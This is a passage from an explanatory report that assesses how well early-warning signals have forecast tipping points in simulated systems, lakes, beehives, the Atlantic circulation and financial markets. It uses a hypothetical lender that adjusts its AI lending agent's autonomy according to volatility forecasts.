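The distance scale helped mainly when the network had examples to learn from. With two examples, a network that the developers trained only on whether each episode ended in a shift reached an AUC of 0.67 on 12 simulated systems, compared with 0.91 for the same kind of network trained on the distance scale. Without examples, the scores were almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.72.

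### How well TipPFN did

Sevinchan and colleagues tested TipPFN on the 12 simulated systems and three sets of measured data. Eight of the simulated systems shift at a threshold. They include models of a harvested population, predators and prey, vaccination and the Atlantic currents. The other four shift because conditions change too fast, a kind of shift that was not in TipPFN's training data. The measured data cover water fleas on a shrinking food supply, pressure in a combustion chamber, and brain activity in people with epilepsy.

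The threshold tests were hard because the comparison cases included systems that approached the threshold without reaching it. Each detector received at most 128 readings, the last taken up to 80 steps before the critical moment. The table gives the average AUC over these lead times, with two examples for TipPFN.

| Test data | TipPFN | Bury and colleagues | Trend in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic threshold systems (3) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
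| More realistic threshold models (5) | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Models with too fast a change (4) | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Water fleas | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Combustion chamber | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

TipPFN seems to give warning even of shifts caused by fast change, but a further test by its developers puts this in doubt. The 14 extra variables in the simulations responded directly to outside conditions and to the distance from the threshold, and a simple linear formula could use them to recover most of that distance. TipPFN could therefore get part of the answer directly from these variables, while the older methods were given only one main variable.

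When the developers removed this link, TipPFN's average AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.64, and its lead over the best older method shrank from 0.23 to 0.04. On each of the five more realistic threshold models, at least one older method now did better than TipPFN.

For the shifts caused by fast change, the developers also altered the comparison cases so that both groups had the same conditions until the fast change began. TipPFN's average on these models fell to 0.41, which is worse than guessing, and a network designed for this kind of shift scored only 0.55. These results are consistent with the theory, since a detector has little basis for distinguishing two systems that have so far experienced the same conditions. Part of the drop came from the placement of the test windows. When the developers aligned the windows with the start of the fast change, TipPFN averaged 0.65 across all the data, against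 0.64 for the network of Bury and colleagues.

These results may understate what the approach can do, because the developers trained TipPFN with the extra information and did not retrain it to work without that information. They also argue that forecasters often know something about outside conditions. A lender, for instance, can see interest rates.

Finding suitable examples may be harder. When Sevinchan and colleagues drew the examples from the same type of system with different settings, the AUC on the simulated systems fell to 0.57, below the 0.70 that TipPFN achieved without any examples. A lender would therefore need records of earlier downturns from when the economy worked as it does now. The weakening link between unemployment and car loan defaults suggests such records may not exist.

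The developers also applied TipPFN to six real records without giving it examples. It signalled instability in a power grid two minutes before a blackout in 1996 became apparent. But it crossed its alarm level only after the shift in the record of the end of the Earth's ice-free climate, where Dakos and colleagues had found a clear rise in autocorrelation. Five of the six records end in a shift, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms.

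### Forecasts that break physical laws

*Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues, 2023) describes a Caltech-led method that forecasts shifts using a model trained only on how a system behaves before it tips. The model predicts the future step by step, feeding each prediction into the next. The researchers check whether each prediction obeys a known physical law, such as the rule that air flowing past a wing neither piles up nor disappears. Because the model was not trained on the new state, its predictions there tend to break the law. The method forecasts the shift for the first step at which the violation exceeds a set limit.

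The researchers choose the limit by measuring how far the model's predictions usually stray from the law and estimating the full distribution of these errors. They can then relate the limit to a false alarm rate.

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues used only part of the physics to forecast when low clouds would break up in a simulation with rising carbon dioxide. They forecast the change nearly two and a half years ahead, with an error of only 10 days. They also forecast when the airflow over a wing would stall, including under flow conditions absent from the model's training data. Their method avoided false alarms in a system with no tipping point, while traditional indicators were unreliable on the systems the team studied. Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (2026) calls Caltech-led work in this field "key steps" towards predicting irreversible shifts.

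The lending agent from the first section has the weakness this method exploits, because it learned only from calm years and would fail in a downturn. But to find the point of failure in advance, the lender would need a law that the agent's forecasts visibly break. Accounting rules probably wouldn't work, because a forecast can obey all of them and still predict far too few defaults.

### Beyond the training data

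The evidence for trained detectors is strongest where the new system resembles the simulated ones. *From trends to optimized forecasts* cites Dablander and Bury (2022), *Deep learning for tipping points: preprocessing matters*, on false alarms outside the training data, and adds that developers need a representative set of cases in which no shift occurs, since acting on a false alarm can be expensive. A detector trained on too few kinds of harmless change may raise a false alarm on an unfamiliar one.

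The same review says in-context learning has "reasonable skill" on shifts caused by noise and fast change, even when the training covered only thresholds. TipPFN's results without the extra information give little support to that judgement for fast change.

A close resemblance to the training data doesn't guarantee success either. Sevinchan and colleagues compared stretches of the combustion record with their simulations and found that at least 94 percent of the stretches with 32 or more readings were similar to something in TipPFN's training data. Yet TipPFN's AUC on that record was 0.52, barely better than guessing. A lender's data could therefore resemble a detector's training data without giving the lender any reason to trust the alarm.

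## How well have the signals worked in ecosystems and climate?

The most favourable evidence for early-warning signals comes from experiments in which researchers cause the shift themselves, and the results get weaker as the tests come closer to real forecasting. A forecaster works with noisy measurements from a real system, does not know whether a shift is coming, and cannot look at later data. Few studies test the signals under all of these conditions.

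### Lakes that researchers pushed

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues tested the theory on a whole lake. Small fish dominated Peter Lake, in the northern United States, and ate the tiny animals that graze on algae. The lake had 39 adult largemouth bass, which prey on small fish. The team added 12 more in the summer of 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass produced almost 1,300 young. The small fish dwindled or hid in the shallows, larger grazers became more common, and the amount of algae began to swing widely. The team compared Peter Lake with a neighbouring lake that had the same weather but where bass already dominated.

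Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. Each day, the team calculated its main indicators from the previous 28 days of data. Variance in Peter Lake was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and at times far higher than in the comparison lake. For weeks in both years, Peter Lake barely recovered from small disturbances. By mid-August 2010, its small fish, grazers and algae had reached levels similar to those in the comparison lake.

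The warning signs in Peter Lake appeared more than a year before the change was complete, but after it had begun. A lender would measure lead time to the start of a downturn, so Peter Lake is not evidence of a year's usable warning. Carpenter and colleagues also describe their conditions as ideal. They changed the lake slowly, measured it often, had a comparison lake and knew what was causing the shift. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* adds that the method requires intense and continuous monitoring, which may not be practical everywhere.

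*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports on six lake-years, each one lake followed for one year. The team added nutrients to provoke blooms of cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae. They tracked the standard deviation and autocorrelation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen, and recorded an alarm when an indicator moved well away from its value in an untreated lake. Blooms occurred in five of the six lake-years. At least one indicator gave a warning before the peak in all but one instance, and larger blooms set off more alarms.

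The warnings came between 1 and 61 days before a bloom. Some left time to act, and in a later experiment researchers stopped a bloom after a warning. A lender that needs 32 days to restrict its agent would have finished in time after a 61-day warning, but a month late after a 1-day warning.

"At least one indicator" is also an easy standard to meet. Suppose a team tracks six independent indicators, and each gives a false alarm in one out of five years without a bloom. At least one of them would then give a false alarm in 74 percent of those years. Researchers therefore have to weigh the alarms against their false alarm rate.

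*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* makes this comparison using a new fertilisation experiment and earlier ones, including records from lakes without added nutrients. Depending on what the sensors measured, standard-deviation alarms were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when nutrients were pushing a lake towards a bloom as when they were not. Autocorrelation did much worse, with alarms that were rarer and, for every variable, no more frequent before a bloom than in lakes that were not being fertilised. Two indicators calculated from maps of the lake gave little or no warning.

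The standard deviation's success is harder to interpret because autocorrelation, which is better evidence that recovery has slowed, failed. The standard deviation may rise simply because a lake with more algae has larger swings. If so, it could still be a useful alarm for blooms, but there would be less reason to expect it to work in a different system, such as a credit market.

### Records from lakes under ordinary monitoring

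Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, studied five lakes in Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and the United States. They chose lakes that had changed suddenly and that ecologists understood well. They used 16 records of measurements such as water clarity and the abundance of particular species, each ending at a sudden change. They calculated four indicators for each record: autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness, and the density ratio, which compares the strength of slow fluctuations with that of fast ones.

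At least one of the four indicators moved in the expected direction in 14 of the 16 records. A trend can only go up or down, so chance would get each direction right about half the time. Autocorrelation and the density ratio rose in the same ten records, so together they provide little more information than one indicator. If the four indicators are counted as three independent coin tosses, chance would also produce at least one success in 14 of 16 records on average. Of all 64 trends, 36 went in the expected direction, and chance would give about 32.

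Gsell and colleagues also compared each trend with trends in artificial records that had no approaching shift. Only three of the 64 trends were significant in more than half of these comparisons. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in only five records, and all four indicators moved as expected in only one.

When the team removed the last years of each record and repeated the analysis, at least one indicator would have given a warning between one and more than ten years ahead in 14 of the 16 records. But in 17 instances, the trend already went in the expected direction when only three years of data were left. A warning that starts this early and never stops is little help to a lake manager deciding when to act.

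One possible explanation is that many of these changes were not critical transitions, in which case the theory gives no reason to expect a warning. O'Brien and colleagues examined this in nine lakes on three continents, counting each lake's microscopic plants and microscopic animals as separate cases. To count as a critical transition, a change had to be abrupt both over time and in relation to temperature and nutrients. The records also had to show two distinct states, with signs that both could exist under the same conditions. Only four of the 18 cases qualified, and no lake qualified for both its plants and its animals. In Lake Washington, which Gsell and colleagues had also studied, only the plants qualified. O'Brien and colleagues call these classifications a best guess, because monitoring records alone cannot prove what caused a shift.

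They then tested whether the signals could distinguish 44 records that led up to a critical transition from 242 that did not. For each method, they cleaned the data in the way that gave the best results on the lakes with a transition, so the scores are more likely too high than too low. The best method combined several species and used all data up to each date. It was right with a probability of 0.59 on monthly data and 0.71 on yearly data, but both margins of error include 0.5. The traditional method of following one species through a rolling window scored 0.29 on yearly data.

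A neural network called EWSNet recognised 92 percent of the monthly records that led to a transition, but only 20 percent of those that did not. A second version, which its developers trained on rescaled data, recognised 12 percent and 77 percent respectively. This change had turned a network that almost always signalled a transition into one that rarely did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the first version may still be worth using where missing a shift does more harm than intervening needlessly.

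According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, theory gives stronger reason to expect slowing down in shallow lakes than in any other ecosystem they review. They describe one lake whose sediments recorded flickering years before the water turned permanently murky. However, they also discuss models in which growing pressure makes the basin of attraction narrower and steeper, so that recovery speeds up and variance and autocorrelation fall before the shift. Some of the falling trends in real lakes could therefore be warnings too, but if forecasters count both rises and falls as warnings, any trend will qualify.

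### Ten beehives

Most of these studies don't compare systems that collapsed with similar ones that survived. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for honeybee colonies. It first checks whether theory predicts a signal. In three models of a colony, the healthy population shrinks as the death rate of foraging bees rises, and reaches zero at a critical rate. Recovery from disturbances slows as the death rate nears that point, so the standard signals should appear.

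They then simulated the simplest of these models to find out how much data the signal needs. With one year of data, they found no lasting, statistically significant signal, whether they sampled the colony ten times a day or far less often. In simulations lasting 10,000 days, the signal became significant after about 1,600 days (more than four years) if they sampled more often than once every 100 days. Colonies infested with the *Varroa* mite can collapse within one or two years.

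The real data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Mites infested five hives, and their colonies collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five against mites, and those colonies survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Bees keep their hive near 35°C in summer, so a falling or unsteady temperature may indicate a weakening colony. Proverbio and colleagues calculated the indicators as a forecaster would, using only the data available by each date.

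Variance and autocorrelation often rose over time, particularly in the infested hives, but they also rose in hives that survived. The table shows how well the trend in each indicator separated the two groups. For mean temperature, the warning sign was a steady decline.

| Indicator | AUC with daily averages | AUC with readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
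| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | not tested | 0.48 |
| Spectral slope (balance of slow and fast fluctuations) | not tested | 0.50 |

An AUC of 0.32 means that variance usually rose more consistently in the colonies that survived. Only the plain mean did better than guessing in both versions of the data.

Ten hives are too few to rank the indicators with any confidence. If each hive counts as one case, an indicator with no predictive power would score between 0.32 and 0.68 in about 70 percent of such experiments, and every figure in the table falls within that range. The study therefore can't show that variance is worse than chance or that the mean is better. But its results make it unlikely that any of these indicators separates the two groups almost perfectly.

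Proverbio and colleagues also tested when an alarm based on mean temperature would have sounded. They chose the alarm level that best separated the hives in the same data, which favours the method. With 20-minute readings, the alarm sounded in all five infested hives, but also in all five that survived. It came 17 to 38 days before an abrupt change in the temperature record in four of the infested hives, and 19 to 31 days before one in three of the surviving hives. With daily averages, it missed two of the infested hives and still sounded in every surviving one. The lead time before collapse is unknown because the colonies' exact dates of death are unknown.

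The poor results have several possible causes. Hive temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength, and in some hives it stayed steady while the number of bees fell. Successive disturbances resembled each other, which can hide a signal or imitate one. Deaths may also have risen too quickly for the theory to apply.

Proverbio and colleagues nevertheless think that an imperfect alert a month ahead could help beekeepers who can take preventive action. This depends on whether the alert singles out the hives at risk. If it sounds for every hive, beekeepers would treat them all, which they could do routinely without sensors.

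Plain measurements also did best in a study of algal blooms in eight US lakes. Tassone, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms*, estimated how much oxygen organisms in each lake produced and used, and looked for warning signals in these estimates. The signals preceded 86 percent of blooms, but directly measured water quality, particularly temperature and chlorophyll, gave the main warnings. A simple alarm threshold also produced more detections and fewer false alarms than Kendall's τ.

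### Why most published studies report success

The literature as a whole looks much more favourable. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, screened 887 publications and found 229 that had applied early-warning signals to real data. Of these, 67.8 percent reported a positive result, 3.4 percent a negative one, 24.7 percent were mixed and 4.8 percent were inconclusive. Vasilis Dakos also worked on the lake study by Gsell and colleagues, and Els Weinans worked on both the review and the honeybee study, so this isn't a dispute between rival camps.

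Part of the gap comes from how the review defines success. A result is positive if researchers found a warning and negative if they found none or a trend in the wrong direction. A study that tests several indicators or datasets and gets both kinds of result is mixed. A study like Gsell and colleagues', in which 28 of 64 trends failed, is therefore mixed and does not add to the 3.4 percent.

These definitions leave out false alarms unless a study looks for them. If Proverbio and colleagues had monitored only the five infested hives, which collapsed, they could have reported that variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, and their result might have looked positive. That would have been an instance of the prosecutor's fallacy. They found the false alarms because they also monitored five surviving hives.

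Hindsight also helps the analyst, because someone who knows when a lake shifted can use that knowledge to choose the variable, the window and the method of removing trends. A forecaster has to make these choices before knowing which will work. O'Brien and colleagues found that the best way of preparing the data differed between the five types of method they tested. Dakos and colleagues point out that most of the studies they reviewed were done in hindsight, and that the studies used different standards of statistical significance.

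The review's figures on individual indicators are consistent with this. Of 65 indicators, 44 appeared in only one study. The least-used indicators had mostly positive results, while widely used ones such as variance and autocorrelation had results of every kind. Some specialised indicators may be better because researchers designed them for one system. But indicators that appeared in only one study have not been retested, so any success they had may not be repeatable.

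Journals' preference for positive results probably adds to the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Positive results outnumber negative ones by about 20 to 1. If the signals succeeded and failed equally often, 19 of every 20 failures would have to go unpublished to produce this ratio. The definitions, the choice of cases and hindsight can explain the ratio without such an extreme bias.

None of these explanations undermines the evidence from controlled experiments. The Peter Lake team chose the lake and stated what it expected before adding the fish, and the comparison lake did not show the same signals. Slowing down is real, and researchers can measure it under good conditions. But the published success rate is much weaker evidence of how often an alarm in an unfamiliar system will be right.

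### A date for the Atlantic

The best-known attempt at a real forecast concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. The northward flow also brings salt, which makes the water dense enough to sink. If rain and melting ice dilute this water, less of it sinks, so the flow weakens and brings even less salt. This feedback could in principle stop the circulation.

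Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* that the circulation would tip around the middle of this century. The IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science, had judged a full collapse unlikely before 2100. Direct measurements of the circulation didn't go back far enough, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures in the northern North Atlantic, adjusted for global warming. They fitted the saddle-node equation to these temperatures and calculated when the circulation would reach its threshold if conditions kept worsening at the same pace.

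*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip. The records had a downward trend and shocks that became more persistent over time. The method predicted a tipping date for every record because it assumes that the system will tip. On records from a saddle-node system with independent shocks and steadily worsening conditions, it did better than two simpler methods. When the shocks in that system became more persistent over time, the predicted dates were too early.

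The estimated date also depended heavily on the data. Historical sea temperatures have many gaps, and research groups fill them in different ways. One common technique damps the fluctuations where ships took few measurements, so the variance in the resulting record would have risen as coverage improved, even if the ocean had not changed. Variance rose over the whole period in the dataset that the Ditlevsens used, but not in the alternatives.

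Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the method to the same temperature index in different datasets and got tipping dates from the 2000s to the 3000s. When they also used other indices of the circulation, the dates extended beyond the year 4700. They then tried 200 versions of a single dataset, which represent the uncertainty in its measurements, and got dates spanning several thousand years. For some indices, almost a quarter of the versions gave no tipping date.

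The assumption about future conditions is also doubtful. The warming effect of carbon dioxide has increased roughly linearly since 1850, but Ben-Yami and colleagues note that this would continue only in an extreme scenario with a rapidly growing fossil-fuel economy. Air pollution has probably offset some of the circulation's past weakening, so the pressure on it may not have grown steadily in the past either.

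They criticize the estimated collapse date more than the underlying signal. Earlier work by the same group accounted for the data uncertainty and still found significantly slower recovery in Atlantic temperatures. When they included the same uncertainty in estimating the date, the results ranged from 2050 to never. The evidence that this part of the ocean has become less stable is therefore stronger than any estimate of when the circulation might collapse.

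### What newer Atlantic research adds

In climate models, researchers can test the signals on a collapse they observe from beginning to end. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports up to 250 years of warning in one such simulation, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The signal's strength also varied with latitude. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) reports that, in another model, the standard signals depended on the period analysed.

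They proposed instead watching how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, a physical quantity that reached a minimum before the collapse in their simulations. Estimates for the real ocean suggest that the circulation is heading towards tipping, but they don't give a date. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes another possible physical sign. In a detailed ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream moved 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward trend since 1993, though so far it resembles the gradual movement that came before the jump in the simulation. A warning decades ahead would be very useful, but this one comes from a single simulation in which fresh water increased slowly.

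The real climate is changing fast, which weakens the standard signals. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated the saddle-node equation while moving conditions from λ = −1 to λ = 1 over 15 units of time. The system passed its threshold halfway through, but variance and autocorrelation didn't rise strongly until long afterwards, just before the visible collapse. By then, returning conditions to just below the threshold might no longer have prevented the collapse. The signal was even weaker when he estimated it from single records, as a forecaster must, rather than from thousands of simulations at once.

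Fast change can also cause false alarms. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) reports that, in a simplified model of the Atlantic, the standard indicators tended to classify runs that did not tip as about to tip.

Choosing what to measure is also difficult. In several climate models, the strength of the circulation shows no warning before it collapses. According to Lohmann, researchers searched a simulated collapse for places and variables where fluctuations rose, and found just as many where they fell. In real records of sea temperature and salinity, fluctuations also rise in some regions and fall in neighbouring ones. Lohmann calls the current evidence from these signals highly uncertain.

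Lohmann describes the resulting problem as a catch-22. Scientists liked the signals because they seemed to work without a realistic model of the system. But scientists need detailed knowledge of the system's possible states to establish that a rise in variance comes from slower recovery and that a major collapse would follow. A model of the Atlantic, for example, can have intermediate states in which only part of the circulation has stopped, and slower recovery might precede a shift to one of these states rather than a major collapse. Global Tipping Points (2023), an international assessment, likewise requires independent evidence that a system can tip before anyone treats the signals as a warning.

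A loss of stability also need not lead to the collapse of the whole Atlantic overturning circulation. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic*, a study of records preserved in the shells of clams and other bivalves, identifies one episode a century ago and another now. The circulation did not collapse after the first. Recent work has also found processes that may stabilise it. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that climate models agree on further weakening until 2100. The circulation does not collapse abruptly this century in any of the models behind the latest IPCC assessment, but the IPCC has lowered its confidence in that result from "high".

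No one has monitored a collapse of the Atlantic circulation with modern instruments, so researchers can't judge warnings of one by how earlier warnings turned out. Lohmann therefore calls this a "zero-shot" problem, one that forecasters have to get right without a previous case to learn from. He contrasts it with market crashes, which are also hard to predict but have happened often enough for researchers to test their methods on past ones.

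## What does clustered volatility forecast in financial markets?

In financial markets, large price moves tend to follow large ones, and small moves tend to follow small ones. This clustering makes volatility, the typical size of price moves, partly predictable. After a turbulent day, a trader can expect more turbulence but can't predict whether prices will rise or fall.

Benoit Mandelbrot described this volatility clustering in 1963, in a study of cotton prices. In 1982 Robert Engle built it into a forecasting model called ARCH, in which the variance expected next depends on the size of recent surprises. Tim Bollerslev extended the model in 1986. His version, GARCH, also carries over part of the previous forecast, so it needs only three numbers to describe turbulence that fades over months. Its simplest form, GARCH(1,1), is:

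**σ²(t+1) = ω + a·r²(t) + b·σ²(t)**

The term σ²(t+1) is the variance forecast for tomorrow, and σ²(t) is the model's forecast for today. Today's return, r(t), is the percentage change in price minus its average. The number a sets how strongly today's move affects the forecast, and b sets how much of the old forecast carries over. The constant ω stops the forecast from shrinking to zero in quiet markets. If a and b add to less than 1, the forecast drifts back to a long-run level of ω/(1 − a − b).

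### Before and after a fall

Suppose ω = 0.02, a = 0.08 and b = 0.90. The long-run variance is then 0.02/0.02 = 1, or a standard deviation of 1 percent a day. The variance starts at this level, and one day the market falls by 5 percent, or five standard deviations. The variance forecast from the evening before is still 1, because nothing in the earlier returns indicated a fall. The forecast for the following day is 0.02 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.92.

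Since a + b = 0.98, the forecast excess over 1 shrinks by 2 percent each day. It halves in about 34 trading days, or seven weeks.

| Day | Forecast variance | Standard deviation of daily returns |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the fall (forecast the evening before) | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| Next trading day | 2.92 | 1.71% |
| 34 trading days after that | 1.97 | 1.40% |
| 114 trading days after that | 1.19 | 1.09% |

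If returns follow a normal distribution, the model's estimated chance of a fall of at least 5 percent was about one in 3.5 million for the day it happened, and about one in 580 for another such fall the next day. Analysts often replace the normal distribution with one that allows for more extreme moves, but this raises the estimated chance of a crash on every day and doesn't identify the day it will happen.

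The model therefore forecasts how long turbulence will last much better than when it will start. The lender in the first section needed a little over 32 days to restrict its agent fully. If it began the day after the fall, the model forecasts that about 63 percent of the excess variance would remain when it finished. GARCH could help this lender decide how long to keep its agent restricted after the fall, but it would have given no lead time to restrict the agent beforehand.

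A crash that came after months of growing price swings would be different, because the forecast would rise beforehand.

### Do markets slow down before they crash?

Researchers have looked for such a build-up, and for critical slowing down, in the records of past crashes. They can't use daily returns to measure slowing down because, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) points out, the lag-1 autocorrelation of returns is close to zero in an efficient market, where traders have already exploited any predictable pattern. Raw prices are also unsuitable because each day's price is close to the previous day's, which keeps the autocorrelation close to 1 even when nothing is wrong. Researchers therefore subtract a smoothed trend from the logarithm of the price and analyze what is left.

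Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, measured autocorrelation and variance before crashes in three US and two European stock indices. For the Dow Jones, they used about four years of prices before each of the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, stopping at the market's peak, at least a month before the crash. Autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none, but variance rose strongly before all four crashes. The other indices gave similar results, although the rise in variance was less certain in some of them.

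This combination fits a basin that keeps its shape while the shocks grow, because larger shocks raise only the variance. Guttal and colleagues conclude that increasingly strong shocks push the market out of a state that is still stable, and that crashes are probably not critical transitions.

They then searched 115 years of Dow data for every period in which variance rose as steeply as it had before the crashes, and found 16. Five came before the four great crashes, four came before lesser crises such as the oil shock of 1973, and seven were false alarms. If only the great crashes count, 11 of the 16 were false. By their dates, the warning came about two months before the oil shock but more than four years before the crash of 2000. The seven false alarms lasted just over eight years in total, and a lender that tightened its agent's limits whenever the signal was on would have kept them tight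 for all of that time.

The warning also depends on how analysts measure variability. When Guttal and colleagues used the variance of returns, which is what GARCH forecasts, they found no consistent strong rise before the 1987 crash on the NASDAQ or the 2000 crash on the Dow and the S&P 500.

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, found more mixed results across four crises. They used six daily series, including stock indices, the TED spread (the gap between the interest rates on interbank loans and US Treasury bills) and the VIX (an index of the volatility implied by option prices). They analyzed the last 200 and the last 500 trading days before each crisis, with windows of half that length. They reshuffled the daily changes 1,000 times to estimate how often an equally strong upward trend would arise by chance. The table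 gives Kendall's τ for the autocorrelation, with the probability of such a chance trend in brackets.

| Crisis and series | Last 200 days | Last 500 days |
|---|---|---|
| Black Monday 1987, S&P 500 | 0.78 (0.045) | −0.57 (0.838) |
| Asian crisis 1997, Hang Seng | −0.29 (0.668) | 0.39 (0.251) |
| Dot-com crash 2000, NASDAQ | −0.67 (0.900) | −0.56 (0.825) |
| Financial crisis 2008, S&P 500 | −0.64 (0.866) | −0.56 (0.833) |
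| Financial crisis 2008, TED spread | 0.49 (0.193) | −0.38 (0.702) |
| Financial crisis 2008, VIX | −0.60 (0.872) | −0.51 (0.825) |

Autocorrelation fell in nine of the 12 cases, and in three of the six series the direction depended on how much data was used. It rose significantly only in the 200 days before Black Monday. Diks and colleagues treat this rise as evidence of slowing down, but the evidence is weak because they ran 36 tests in all, including tests of the standard deviation and another measure of dependence. Chance alone would produce about two p-values below 0.05 in that many tests. They found two, the Black Monday rise and another that they traced to a flaw in their calculation.

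The standard deviation did not rise significantly at the usual 5 percent level before any of the crises, so the study gives little support to the rising variability that Guttal and colleagues found. It doesn't refute their finding either, because the two teams studied different crises and used different window lengths.

Diks and colleagues suggest several reasons why slowing down might be absent. One is that prices have no fixed level to return to, so there may be no basin to flatten. Another is that traders, unlike algae, react to forecasts. If they believe a warning of a crash, they may sell at once and bring the crash forward.

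Newer studies have also found little slowing down. *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions* (2024) looked at 20 percent falls in single stocks and found a weak rise in volatility beforehand but no trend in autocorrelation. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) used slowing down in small investors' orders to predict changes in how large investors' trades move prices. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.56, barely better than guessing.

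### Calm years before banking crises

Over longer periods, low volatility may be a worse sign than high volatility. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) compared monthly stock prices from 60 countries, going back as far as 1800, with the dates of 259 banking crises. They measured how far each year's volatility was above or below its slow-moving trend, using only data available at the time. The level of volatility did not predict crises once they accounted for factors such as inflation and public debt, but long periods of unusually low volatility did. The effect was strongest when low volatility had lasted five years.

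Low volatility alone distinguished the years before a crisis from other years with an AUC of 0.76. It also had some predictive power in a stricter test, in which Danielsson and colleagues forecast each year after 1980 using only earlier data.

The link is absent before the First World War, when few people owned shares, and is stronger in developed countries than in emerging ones. It also disappears in a sample of 24 mostly rich countries between 1967 and 2006. Danielsson and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crises in that sample. That is plausible, but it means the result depends on pooling very different countries and periods.

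They argue that calm encourages risk-taking, an idea they trace to the economist Hyman Minsky. Lenders who have seen few losses feel safe and lend more, including to weaker borrowers. Banks also use recent volatility in the models that limit their risk. Suppose a bank with $10 million of its own capital limits the standard deviation of its daily gains and losses to $1 million. If the standard deviation of daily price changes is 1 percent, it can hold $100 million of assets. When volatility halves, the same limit allows $200 million, and the bank borrows the difference. A 5 percent fall in prices would then cost the bank all of its capital instead of half.

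Danielsson and colleagues found both effects in more recent data. After long calm periods, credit rose further above its trend, and so did the ratio of banks' assets to their own capital. Credit growth is a well-known predictor of banking crises.

Calm before a banking crisis is compatible with rising variability before a stock market crash, because markets may be quiet for years while debts build up, and price swings may then grow in the last months. A forecaster who treats low volatility as a sign of safety will be most confident while the debts are building up.

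### Loosening limits when markets are quiet

Suppose the lender ties its agent's autonomy to the GARCH forecast. At a forecast variance of 1, the agent may set credit limits of up to $10,000 without approval, and this cap is inversely proportional to the forecast standard deviation. After the 5 percent fall, the cap drops to about $5,900. But if squared returns average 0.5 for several months, the forecast settles at (0.02 + 0.04)/0.10 = 0.6, and the cap rises to about $12,900.

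The rule gives the agent more freedom in calm years, when lenders tend to take too much risk. The agent's own estimates will also look good then, because few customers default. When volatility returns, the rule restricts the agent again, but customers already have the higher limits.

A simple correction is to keep $10,000 as a standing cap and let the volatility forecast lower it but never raise it. The lender then gives up some business in quiet years.

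The findings on calm years are a stronger argument against loosening than for tightening. They concern whole countries, so they provide little evidence of how one lender's rule would perform. A signal that builds up over five years also does not show when a restriction should begin. In *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that investors often overextend themselves in calm periods, which makes later stress more likely, but they try to forecast that stress only up to a year ahead.

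### Stress indicators that learn from data

Machine learning can combine volatility with many other signals. Schmitt (2026), in *Algorithmic Monitoring*, built an index that estimates the chance that the US stock market will be stressed the next month. A month counts as stressed if the market falls by at least 5 percent or volatility is in roughly the highest tenth of its past values. The inputs describe how individual stocks behave, such as how widely their returns differ and how many fall sharply on the same day. Schmitt re-estimated the model every month using only past data and tested it on 239 months between 2005 and 2024, of which 38 were stressed.

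The index had an AUC of 0.80. A simple model using only the previous month's market return and volatility scored 0.75, and the difference was not statistically significant. Two machine-learning methods, both more flexible, scored 0.73 and 0.76. Much of the index's skill may therefore come from volatility clustering. The test also includes the later months of a crisis, which are easier to predict than the first because the market is already in turmoil. The AUC therefore doesn't show how well the index forecasts the start of a crisis, which is the forecast needed to tighten AI autonomy in advance.

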